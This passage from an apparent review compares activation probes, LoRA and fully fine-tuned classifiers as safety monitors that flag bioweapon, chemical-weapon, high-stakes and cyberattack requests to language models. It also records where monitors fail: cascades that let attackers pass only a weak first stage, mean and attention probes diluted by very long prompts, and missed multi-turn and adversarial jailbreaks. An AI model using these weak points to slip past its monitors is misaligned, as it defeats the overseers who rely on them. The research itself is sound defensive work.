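The partly retrained monitors did much worse on familiar data than their test results would suggest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured validation loss, the average penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, on the last 100 batches of training, about 3,200 prompts. Each prompt appeared only once in training, so the loss reflects predictions on new examples of a familiar kind. The partly retrained monitors had much higher losses than fully fine-tuned models that did equally well on the test. Their losses were similar to those of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. A developer choosing by validation loss would have picked L over the version of XL with one retrained layer, and would have used several times the computation without detecting more.

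According to the researchers, the partly retrained monitors are built on a larger model, which helps them generalize to unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that doesn't show up in the training data. A small model retrained in full can adapt every layer to patterns in synthetic prompts, such as recurring phrasings and templates. This lowers its validation loss but helps little with prompts that people wrote. A single retrained layer of XL has less capacity to learn those patterns, but it uses the features of a stronger model.

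Other experiments support the part of this explanation about size. Sharma and colleagues fully fine-tuned five model sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data. The larger models were more robust, and their prompt classifiers lost less performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Wu and Wei found a similar benefit for probes on fixed models. They tested 20 models from five families on six safety tasks and measured the probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N:

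error = A · N^(−α)

For the Qwen2.5 family, α was 0.22 on true and false statements, so doubling the model's size multiplied the error by about 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. In the other families, a doubling multiplied the error by between 0.76 and 0.93. The probe also needed fewer labels on larger models. To get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, it needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the experiment shows that these distinctions are easier to read in larger models, but not that the advantage grows on unfamiliar data, which the explanation requires.

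Part of the puzzle may also come from comparing validation loss, which depends on how confident a monitor is, with log-space AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks prompts. Suppose one monitor gives every harmful prompt 0.6 and every harmless prompt 0.4. Its ranking is perfect, but its loss is 0.51. Another monitor gives harmful prompts 0.99 and harmless ones 0.01, except for 2% of each, where it swaps the two scores. Its loss is only 0.10, yet at a 1% false-positive rate it catches no harmful prompts, because 2% of harmless prompts share its highest score. If retraining a single layer produces less confident predictions, some of the gap in loss would have no effect on detection.

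Retraining only the last layer of L would test the size explanation more directly. If L also kept most of its test performance despite a high validation loss, limited retraining would explain the pattern better than size. The study tried final-layer retraining only in XL, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### Costs and two-stage monitors

Much of the computation that the retrained layer adds comes from the suffix, which the suffix probe also needs. Running the suffix through XL accounts for almost all of the suffix probe's 3% extra computation. Because the suffix has a fixed length, it adds proportionally more to a short prompt than to a long one. It can also delay the first word of the reply. A small separate classifier can avoid that delay by running in parallel, even when it uses more computation in total.

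The small baselines might also improve. Their developers trained each one on an amount of data proportional to its size, and the researchers note that more data, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, could make separate classifiers the better choice.

An operator can save more by using one of the cheaper monitors as the first stage of a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the fully fine-tuned XL as the second stage and calculated the cost as

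total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. They ignored harmful prompts because these make up a negligible share of real traffic. If f is 4%, a cascade costs 4.1% of XL with the moving-average probe in front, 8.25% with the retrained layer and 29% with L.

Cascades that start with either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe did better when the budget was below 5% of XL's cost. Under the cost formula, the retrained layer leaves only 0.75 percentage points of a 5% budget for the second stage, so it can pass on fewer than one harmless prompt in a hundred, while the probe can pass on almost five. This crossover, unlike the comparison with L, depends on the illustrative costs.

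Some cascades slightly outperformed XL alone. The researchers think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage clears more of the harmless prompts that XL would have flagged than of the harmful ones it would have caught. But a cascade could be easier to attack, because a prompt that the first stage scores as safe never reaches XL, so the attacker only has to get past the weaker monitor.

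### Attacks aimed at other classifiers

No attacker targeted these monitors directly. The 2,500 human-written test inputs came from people attacking other classifiers. In the main program that Sharma and colleagues describe, those classifiers were fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks may therefore exploit weaknesses that fine-tuned classifiers share, which would make the probes look better by comparison. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues recommended testing with attackers who adapt to the monitor before anyone relied on these scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later ran such tests on a system that combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier.

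## High-stakes and chemical-weapon requests: probes against fine-tuned open models

Two studies ran similar comparisons on open models, whose weights anyone can download. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on one large model with smaller, fully fine-tuned models. One of the smaller models did better than the probes and another did worse. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes and LoRA classifiers on the same models, so differences in model size did not affect the comparison. Which method did better depended on the kind of request.

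### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. A conversation can be high-stakes without anyone misbehaving. The monitor selects conversations for closer review.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. It first invented pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste near a fishing town and a school composting project losing volunteers. It then wrote a short message for each, keeping the two messages similar in length and style. Words like "crisis" and "minor" could reveal the label, so the researchers removed examples containing the most revealing words. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, so a monitor could learn much of the task from vocabulary alone.

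The test data came from six outside datasets: chats that include harmful requests, conversations with tool-using assistants (ToolACE), medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers (Aya Redteaming). These texts differ greatly from the training examples, which averaged 99 tokens, compared with 23 for the Aya prompts and 804 for the ToolACE conversations. GPT-4o labeled the test data too, so a monitor could do well partly by learning which texts GPT-4o labels high-stakes. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 87% of a sample.

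### The attention probe

The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tried six ways of combining the tokens and chose the attention probe, which trains two vectors, v and q. The first gives each token a score, and the second decides how much that score counts:

c_t = v·h_t

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·h_T))

score = σ(a₁c₁ + … + a_T c_T)

The weights a_t add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and c is +6 at one dangerous token and −4 at the others. If q·h is 5 higher at the dangerous token than elsewhere, that token gets 60% of the weight and the prompt scores 0.88. A mean probe would give it 0.02. A longer prompt can still dilute the evidence. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the same dangerous token would get less than 1% of the weight.

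The attention probe did only slightly better than the mean probe and the softmax probe, which uses the same vector to score and weight the tokens. All three use every token. A probe that used only the last token did consistently worse, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on details spread throughout it.

The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many.

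### A large model's probe against smaller retrained models

The fully fine-tuned monitors ranged from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the prompted ones from 1 to 70 billion. The table gives average AUROC over the six test datasets.

| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.929 or 0.970 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fully fine-tuned | above 0.916 |
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
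| Attention probe on Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 |
| Gemma-3-12B, fully fine-tuned | below 0.916 |
| Attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 |
| 1B models, prompted or fully fine-tuned | below 0.887 |

The paper gives two different averages for the prompted 70-billion-parameter model and does not explain the difference, but both are higher than the probe's.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower AUROC than the probes but caught more cases at that false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where a false alarm affects a user. They suggest running the probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%.

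In a cascade, the probe reduces compute by much less than a factor of a million. One cascade passed the 40% of conversations the probe was least sure about to fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the two scores. It performed as well as running the fine-tuned model on every conversation, with about 60% less compute. The probe also improved some monitors that were weaker than it, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. The cascade treated the scores closest to the median as the least certain, which makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, as in these tests. High-stakes cases are rarer in ordinary traffic, so the median would fall among clearly harmless conversations. The researchers don't recommend this selection rule for real deployments.

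### Separating size from retraining

McKenzie and colleagues both fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and trained a probe on it, so their results can separate the effect of retraining from that of model size. On data unlike the training set, the probe averaged 0.887 and the fine-tuned model scored above 0.916, a gap of about 0.03 or more. Moving the probe from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one raised its score by 0.029, not quite enough to match the fine-tuned 8B model.

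This result goes against what Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts for monitors. The fine-tuned model started with a new classification head, the case where the theory predicts damage. However, fine-tuning can still do better under the theory when the pretrained features are poor, and a single layer of the smaller model may not represent "high-stakes" well enough for a probe.

Fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse than the probes, but this may be because of how it was trained. It did about as well as fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the four datasets for which the researchers had set aside development examples, but worse on the other two. Its performance also depended heavily on how many small batches went into each weight update. On the ToolACE development examples, its AUROC was below 0.7 with 128 batches per update and around 0.9 with four. McKenzie and colleagues say that a more thorough search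 for good settings might change the rankings.

The two datasets without development examples are the cleanest test of unfamiliar data, and their results conflict. The probes clearly beat every monitor except prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the Aya prompts, but lost to almost all the monitors on the mental health posts. The two best monitors on Aya both use Llama-3.3-70B, so their advantage may come from the model rather than from leaving it unchanged. The Aya labels are also not very reliable, since human annotators agreed with one another on only 58% of the prompts they checked.

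### Adding a few examples from deployment

An operator who has labeled a few real conversations can use them to improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues started with a probe trained on the synthetic data and trained it further on examples from the development sets, half of them high-stakes. Just 32 examples improved the average AUROC, and with more examples the probe outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both the synthetic and real data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

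A probe has few weights to fit, so it makes sense that it needs little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in 12 models, 100 labeled examples of each class were enough to find a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the direction depended on how the researchers combined the tokens. Within a single layer, the direction for the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one for the largest activations across the prompt. An operator who changes how a probe combines tokens should therefore expect to retrain it.

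The researchers did not give the fine-tuned models any deployment examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes benefit more from such examples than fine-tuned models do. The prompted model saw no examples either, although an operator could have put some in its prompt, so that comparison is also uneven.

### Requiring several windows to agree

McKenzie and colleagues found that single words could mislead their probe. It classified a message about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". *The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme case, in which probes for malicious prompts had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. After the most predictive words were removed, the AUROC fell below 0.10, meaning that the probes ranked most malicious prompts below harmless ones.

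He and colleagues designed their probe to depend less on such words. It scores an exchange while the model is still writing, so it can use only the text so far. For each token, it joins the activations from every layer into one long vector x_t, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. A linear function turns the vector into a score, and the probe averages the scores in a window of 16 tokens:

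z_t = w·x_t + b

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))/16

During training, the exchange's score is σ of the average of its eight highest m_t values. The averaging is meant to require several suspicious windows before the exchange counts as harmful.

Training also penalizes uneven scores in harmless exchanges:

p_t = σ(m_t/2)

μ = (p₁m₁ + … + p_T m_T)/(p₁ + … + p_T)

penalty = (p₁(m₁ − μ)² + … + p_T(m_T − μ)²)/(p₁ + … + p_T)

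The penalty is the variance of the window scores, with higher scores counting more. It grows when a few windows score much higher than the rest, so it discourages the probe from reacting sharply to a technical term in an innocent conversation. The researchers left harmful exchanges out of the penalty because evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

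The eight-window rule adds little protection against a single outlier token, because a new window starts at every token and neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Suppose every token in a text scores −4 except one that scores +92. Each of the 16 windows containing that token averages (92 − 15 × 4)/16 = 2, so the eight highest windows all average 2 and the exchange scores 0.88. The 16-token average does suppress milder outliers. A token that scored +6 would raise its windows only from −4 to about −3.4.

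Even so, the rule clearly helped, though the improvement may not come from requiring independent pieces of evidence. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, log-space AUROC was 65.35% with an earlier rule from Anthropic that uses the same windows but weights all of them by their scores. It rose to 78.83% with the eight-window rule and to 82.15% with the penalty added.

### The same models with a probe or with LoRA

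He and colleagues then compared this probe with LoRA classifiers that answered "yes" or "no". The biology tests included attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers and a set of biology conversations, some of which broke the rules. For chemical weapons, the training data were synthetic single questions, and the harmful test cases came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards. The general high-stakes data were those of McKenzie and colleagues. The log-space AUROC scores were:

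| Requests | Model | Probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.15 | 82.40 |
| Chemistry | not stated | 76.33 | 66.39 |
| General high-stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.50 | 74.00 |

The two chemistry scores are more likely for Qwen3-8B than for Llama-3.1-8B, because the paper's detailed results for the probe average 76.22 on Qwen3-8B and 81.68 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The LoRA classifier adds about 90 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, 344 times as many as the probe, which has about 262,000. The probe has two parameters for each element of its input vector, as a linear layer with one output for each of two classes would.

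The biology result is a tie, because the 0.25-point gap is far smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.6 points for this probe on the chemistry tests. The probe's biology average also combines two very different scores, 96.00 on the dataset with known attacks and 68.29 on the one with biology conversations.

The probe's lead is larger in chemistry, but it had some advantages there. For each domain, the researchers chose which activations the probe would read based on performance, and for chemistry they chose the outputs of the feedforward layers. The usual choice, the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to), scored 12 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B and 6.6 points lower on Qwen3-8B. With it, the probe would have scored about 70 on either model, and its lead over LoRA would have shrunk to roughly 3 points. The probe could also make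 up to 20 passes through the chemistry data, while the LoRA classifier made one. The LoRA classifier had other advantages, since its prompt contained a written definition of what to flag and it could read the whole exchange before answering.

How a probe combined tokens mattered even more than these choices. These are the averages for four of the probes on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Probe | Chemistry | General high-stakes |
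|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Softmax | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Attention | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Eight windows, with penalty | 81.7 | 66.5 |

In chemistry, the best and worst probes differ by 26 points, even though both run on the same unchanged model. Testing only the mean probe would have made LoRA look far better. On general high-stakes conversations, using the attention probe reduces LoRA's lead from 7.5 points to 4.3.

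Model size had a smaller effect. Moving the eight-window probe from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised its chemistry score from 76.22 to 80.48.

### Why the winner changes with the domain

He and colleagues offer two reasons why their probe did worse on general high-stakes conversations. First, those conversations average about 300 tokens, against about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges, so the probe has less text in which to detect sustained intent. Second, "high-stakes" has a loose definition that no expert has checked, whereas the weapons categories follow detailed rules.

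Length does not seem to be the main problem, because the eight-window probe did not fall furthest behind on the shortest texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it trailed the attention probe by 3 points on the Aya prompts, which average 23 tokens, and by 10 points on medical reports, which average 785. It led by 7 points on the ToolACE conversations, which are slightly longer than the medical reports.

The location of the evidence may matter more. The seriousness of a medical report can depend on details throughout it, and a probe that uses only the eight highest-scoring windows ignores most of them. The mean probe, which weights every token equally, scored 88 on those reports, compared with 80 for the eight-window probe. A request for help with a chemical weapon may take up only a short passage in a long exchange, and the mean probe did worst on those requests. This would explain why the best probe changes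 with the domain, but it only partly explains why LoRA wins in one domain and loses in another.

The loose definition doesn't by itself explain LoRA's lead over the probe either. Both learned from the same labels, so unclear labels should have hurt both. They would favor LoRA only if it were better at copying GPT-4o's judgment. It may be, because it can change the model's features and its prompt listed the kinds of risk to look for, including risks to health, money and legal status. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also gave their suffix probe a written question about the exchange. Giving a high-stakes probe the same definition as the LoRA classifier would show how much of LoRA's lead came from the wording.

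The distortion theory doesn't predict the pattern any better. The chemistry monitors were trained on synthetic questions and tested on attacks written by people, and the probe did better, as the theory would suggest. But the high-stakes monitors were also trained on synthetic messages and tested on mostly real text, and there LoRA did better.

Retraining also did not stop the classifier from reacting to keywords. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous biological agents in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, and the fine-tuned classifier's performance fell by a similar amount.

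The probe also did worse on conversations with real users than on exam questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-window probe scored 99.87 when the harmless examples were science exam questions and 68.00 when they were ordinary users' chemistry questions. An operator would see far more users' questions than exam questions, so the average chemistry score probably overstates how well the probe would work in use.

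### Did LoRA really beat full fine-tuning?

He and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifiers in full, and LoRA scored higher on all three models in all three domains. This suggests that LoRA is the better way to train a monitor, but the comparison may not have been fair. The paper gives settings for LoRA, including a learning rate of 0.0002 and one pass through the data, but none for full fine-tuning.

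The missing learning rate matters because LoRA and full fine-tuning need very different rates. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, searched for the best rates on nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and found about 0.001 for LoRA and about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. If He and colleagues used their LoRA rate for both methods, full fine-tuning ran at about seven times its best rate. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* also reports that rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 work best for full fine-tuning. McKenzie and colleagues used 0.00001 for their larger models, which is within that range.

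With learning rates tuned, O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on validation loss in all 72 comparisons, though LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Their models learned to write text for business tasks, not to classify requests, and the validation examples resembled the training data. LoRA could have slightly worse validation loss and still generalize better to new attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found that validation loss poorly predicted how their bioweapon monitors would perform on unfamiliar prompts.

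Alderete and colleagues checked this more directly by testing both methods on unsafe prompts unlike the training data. With conventional learning rates, their fully fine-tuned encoder did better than the LoRA version on all three unfamiliar datasets. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts) was 69.6% against 63.8% on a set that includes synthetic jailbreaks, and 82.4% against 79.1% on real chat prompts. It also flagged fewer harmless prompts that look harmful, 27% against 38%. These results are the opposite of He and colleagues', although Alderete and colleagues used models about twenty times smaller.

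Hyperparameter tuning might have removed these gaps, just as it removed LoRA's deficit on familiar data. At five times the conventional learning rate, LoRA's validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. If larger models behave the same way, a high learning rate alone might not explain why full fine-tuning lost every comparison in He and colleagues' study. Testing this would require repeating the comparison after tuning both methods on examples kept separate from the test data.

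## Cyberattack requests to Gemini: how far a fixed representation can be taken

The weapons-related exchanges that He and colleagues studied averaged about 3,000 tokens, but a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, can hold about a million. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to that model and found that two standard designs missed most requests for cyberattack help inside very long prompts. Changing how the probe combines tokens fixed most of this failure, as did adding long training examples. Neither fix changed Gemini's weights. Adversarial prompts and conversations that turn malicious over several messages remained a problem.

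### Short prompts for training, harder ones for testing

Every probe read a single layer halfway up Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. "Short" meant under 10,000 tokens. The researchers also trained on harmless security questions, but they do not list how many. The test data differed from the training data in several ways:

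- The ordinary harmless prompts were all coding requests, while those used to set the threshold contained no coding.
- Harmless security questions resembled attacks, for example by asking how a well-known data breach happened. Some were single messages and others were whole conversations.
- Long prompts combined a harmless coding request or an attack request with entire code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
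- Multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several messages.
- Adversarial prompts included known jailbreaks and new ones written by an AI model. For the new ones, the researchers checked that Gemini's answer was still harmful.

They also discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the same underlying request appeared in the short training data.

### Choosing a threshold when errors have different costs

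Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each e is the error rate on one dataset. Its weight w is 50 for flagging ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless security questions. The weights reflect that attacks are rare and that false alarms are more tolerable on security questions than on ordinary use.

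The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice the rule minimized

(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate)/55

Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of harmless prompts and misses 8% of attacks. Its error is (25 + 40)/55 = 1.18%. A higher threshold that flags 0.1% and misses 14% has an error of 1.36%, and so does a lower one that flags 1% and misses 5%. The first threshold has the lowest error, so it would be used. Under this rule, removing one point of false alarms justifies up to ten points of extra misses. Because no long prompt influenced the choice, a threshold that suits short prompts could be badly wrong for long ones.

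The researchers used the same weights to summarize the test results. Their published totals match a calculation that averages the rates within each of three groups (two sets of ordinary prompts, two of security questions and five of attacks) and then applies the weights. One more point of false alarms on one set of ordinary prompts therefore raises the total as much as 25 more points of misses on one set of attacks. Missing every long attack would add only 1.75 points to a monitor's total.

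### Four ways to combine a million tokens

The mean linear probe and the attention probe average over the whole prompt, as in the earlier studies. Here, though, every design except the mean probe first passes each activation vector h_t through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector y_t, and gives each token the score v·y_t. The maximum probe, which the researchers call MultiMax, keeps only the highest token score:

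score = the largest v·y_t

The rolling probe applies attention weighting within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

m_t = the attention-weighted average of v·y over tokens t−9 to t

score = the largest m_t

By default, the attention, maximum and rolling probes have ten "heads", each with its own trained vectors, and add up the heads' results. McKenzie and colleagues earlier used a simpler rolling probe that weights every token in the window equally.

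To see how the designs differ on long prompts, suppose that harmless tokens score −4 and dangerous ones score +6. Suppose also that the attention probe has learned to give each dangerous token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of a harmless one.

| Prompt | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Rolling, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, including 20 dangerous ones in a row | −3.8 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |
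| 900,000 tokens, including the same 20 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 900,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +6 by chance | −4.0 | −4.0 | 6 | −3 |

Both averages are diluted in the long prompt, where the attention probe's weight on the dangerous passage falls from 75% to 0.3%.

The maximum probe finds the passage however long the prompt is, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt sets off the probe 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000.

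A rolling window dilutes a stray token with its nine neighbors without diluting a dangerous passage. But attention inside the window can undo this protection. If attention gives the stray token 148 times the weight of each neighbor, the token has 94% of the window's total weight and the window scores 5.4.

### Two repairs that left Gemini unchanged

The results on real long prompts followed the same pattern:

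| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling (the researchers' selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks. The maximum probes caught almost all of them but flagged far too many harmless prompts. The rolling probe did well on both counts.

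Training the attention probe on long prompts worked just as well but cost 22 times as much. If each activation vector held 4,096 two-byte numbers, a single million-token prompt would fill 8 gigabytes for one layer. The full set of long training prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to build a system that kept moving data in and out. The two fixes are hard to rank by accuracy because the difference between them may be only a few attacks. The published miss rates of 3.03% and 1.34% are consistent with seven and about three misses in a test set of about 231 long attacks.

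Before retraining, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, even though it used the same formula and read activations from the same model. The information needed to detect those attacks must therefore have already been in Gemini's activations. This is the strongest evidence so far that a failure under distribution shift can come from the probe or its training data rather than from the representation.

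The rolling probe was trained only on short prompts, but long prompts still influenced its design because the researchers were trying to fix a known failure on them. The same is true of a probe found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, using error rates that included long prompts as feedback, and arrived at one that takes maximums and minimums across the tokens. That probe missed 4.76% of long attacks. An operator who faces an unexpected kind of shift wouldn't have that feedback.

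### Do the repairs work elsewhere?

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found a similar effect of length when comparing detectors of fabricated answers. On the Mistral-Nemo model, taking a maximum instead of a mean raised AUROC by 8.1 points when answers averaged 237 tokens, and by 12.1 points when they averaged 922.

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) hid personal information in documents of 2,048 tokens. On Qwen3.5-9B, a probe that read one averaged vector classified 72% of the documents correctly, and a maximum probe classified all of them correctly. The two probes read different layers, though, so the way they combined tokens may not explain the whole gap. The test also used only 100 documents, which were too few and too short to reveal the false alarms that Gemini's maximum probes raised.

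Adding long examples can help even without training a probe. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) studied a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with those of labeled reference prompts. A separate reference set for long prompts improved detection on medium and long prompts without worsening it on short ones. For moderating long content, sampling activations every 256 tokens gave the best results among the activation-based versions.

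The rolling probe did less well when He and colleagues tried a version of it on open models. With Llama-3.1-8B, its log-space AUROC was 93.41 when the harmless examples were general chats, but 19.58 when they were biology conversations. Their own eight-window probe scored 68.29 on the biology conversations. He and colleagues attribute the rolling probe's low score to its use of the maximum, which means a few technical terms can determine the result. Their version of the rolling probe read every layer of the model instead of one, so it was not an exact copy, but the result suggests that a rolling window helps little when harmless text is full of alarming words. Gemini's selected probe had a milder form of this problem, flagging 6.71% of harmless single-message security questions compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

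The rolling design also has no advantage when training and test data match. On public classification datasets with the Gemma-2 9B model, Kramár and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.983 for the ordinary attention probe and 0.979 for the rolling one.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

The researchers also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same test data. The table gives the overall weighted error and the miss rates on the three kinds of attack that involved neither long prompts nor plain short requests.

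| Monitor | Overall error | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New adversarial prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Rolling probe | 2.64% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
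| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |

The probes read Flash's activations, so comparing them with prompted Flash holds the underlying model constant. Prompted Flash had the lower overall error, but the rolling probe missed half as many long attacks (3.03% against 6.06%), flagged about half as many harmless single-message security questions, and needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling probe outperformed all the language models, but its error in their table is 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The uncertainty is wide enough that this difference means little.

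The ranking also depends on the chosen weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. They changed it because the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. With the earlier weight, the rolling probe's error is 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The probe benefits because its threshold can be adjusted to suit the weights, while the prompted models only return a yes or no. But at the threshold chosen for that weight, it misses 9.96% of long attacks and 69.61% of the new adversarial prompts. The ordinary attention probe ties with Pro at 0.94% even though it misses 92.21% of long attacks. An operator who compares monitors only by weighted error could easily choose one that misses most attacks of a particular kind.

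### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights, and two probes that differ only in this starting point (the seed) can behave quite differently on new data. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. These are the overall test errors for several designs:

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
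|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Maximum | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Choosing a seed on validation data lowered the test error by a mean of 0.8 points and a median of 0.3 across all designs. Choosing a better design mattered much more, as the median rolling probe beat the median linear probe by 3.7 points.

Surprisingly, the attention probe's best seed has an error of 1.8%, lower than that of any monitor in the previous table. Missing 88% of long attacks would alone add 1.5 points to the error, so this seed almost certainly caught most of them, despite training only on short prompts. But the researchers could not identify it using short validation prompts. The attention probe therefore failed on long prompts partly because they could not select the right seed, and even a modest set of long validation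 prompts might have helped, without any long training data.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in image models. Models that perform equally well on familiar data can perform very differently on shifted data, even when only their seeds differ. Larger models trained on more data still had the problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another.

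This variation makes it impossible to name the best Gemini probe. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their seeds and chose the best seed on validation data each time, the rolling probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of cases but beat AlphaEvolve's probe in only 51%.

Fine-tuned monitors also vary between seeds. Alderete and colleagues trained each of theirs with 15 seeds, and the standard deviation of LoRA's accuracy was 1.99 points at the conventional learning rate and 0.65 points at a better one. Training a probe 100 times on stored activations is practical, but few developers could afford to fully fine-tune a large model that many times. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had only three runs per setting for their bioweapon monitors.

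### Multi-turn and adversarial prompts

The selected rolling probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of the new adversarial prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts did not solve either problem.

Some probes missed far fewer attacks, but only by also flagging many harmless inputs. One attention probe that switched to a maximum after training missed 2.70% of multi-turn attacks and 3.94% of new adversarial prompts. It also flagged 70.49% of harmless security conversations and 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

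Fine-tuned classifiers also have trouble with multi-turn attacks. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested groups of small classifiers fine-tuned only on single messages. On 2,400 multi-turn conversations, a group of nine reached an F1 score of 0.704, below its results on single messages. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The classifiers could read only 512 tokens at once, so truncated text may have caused some of the errors. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that retraining on single messages would fix performance on conversations.

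### Change the probe, the data or the model?

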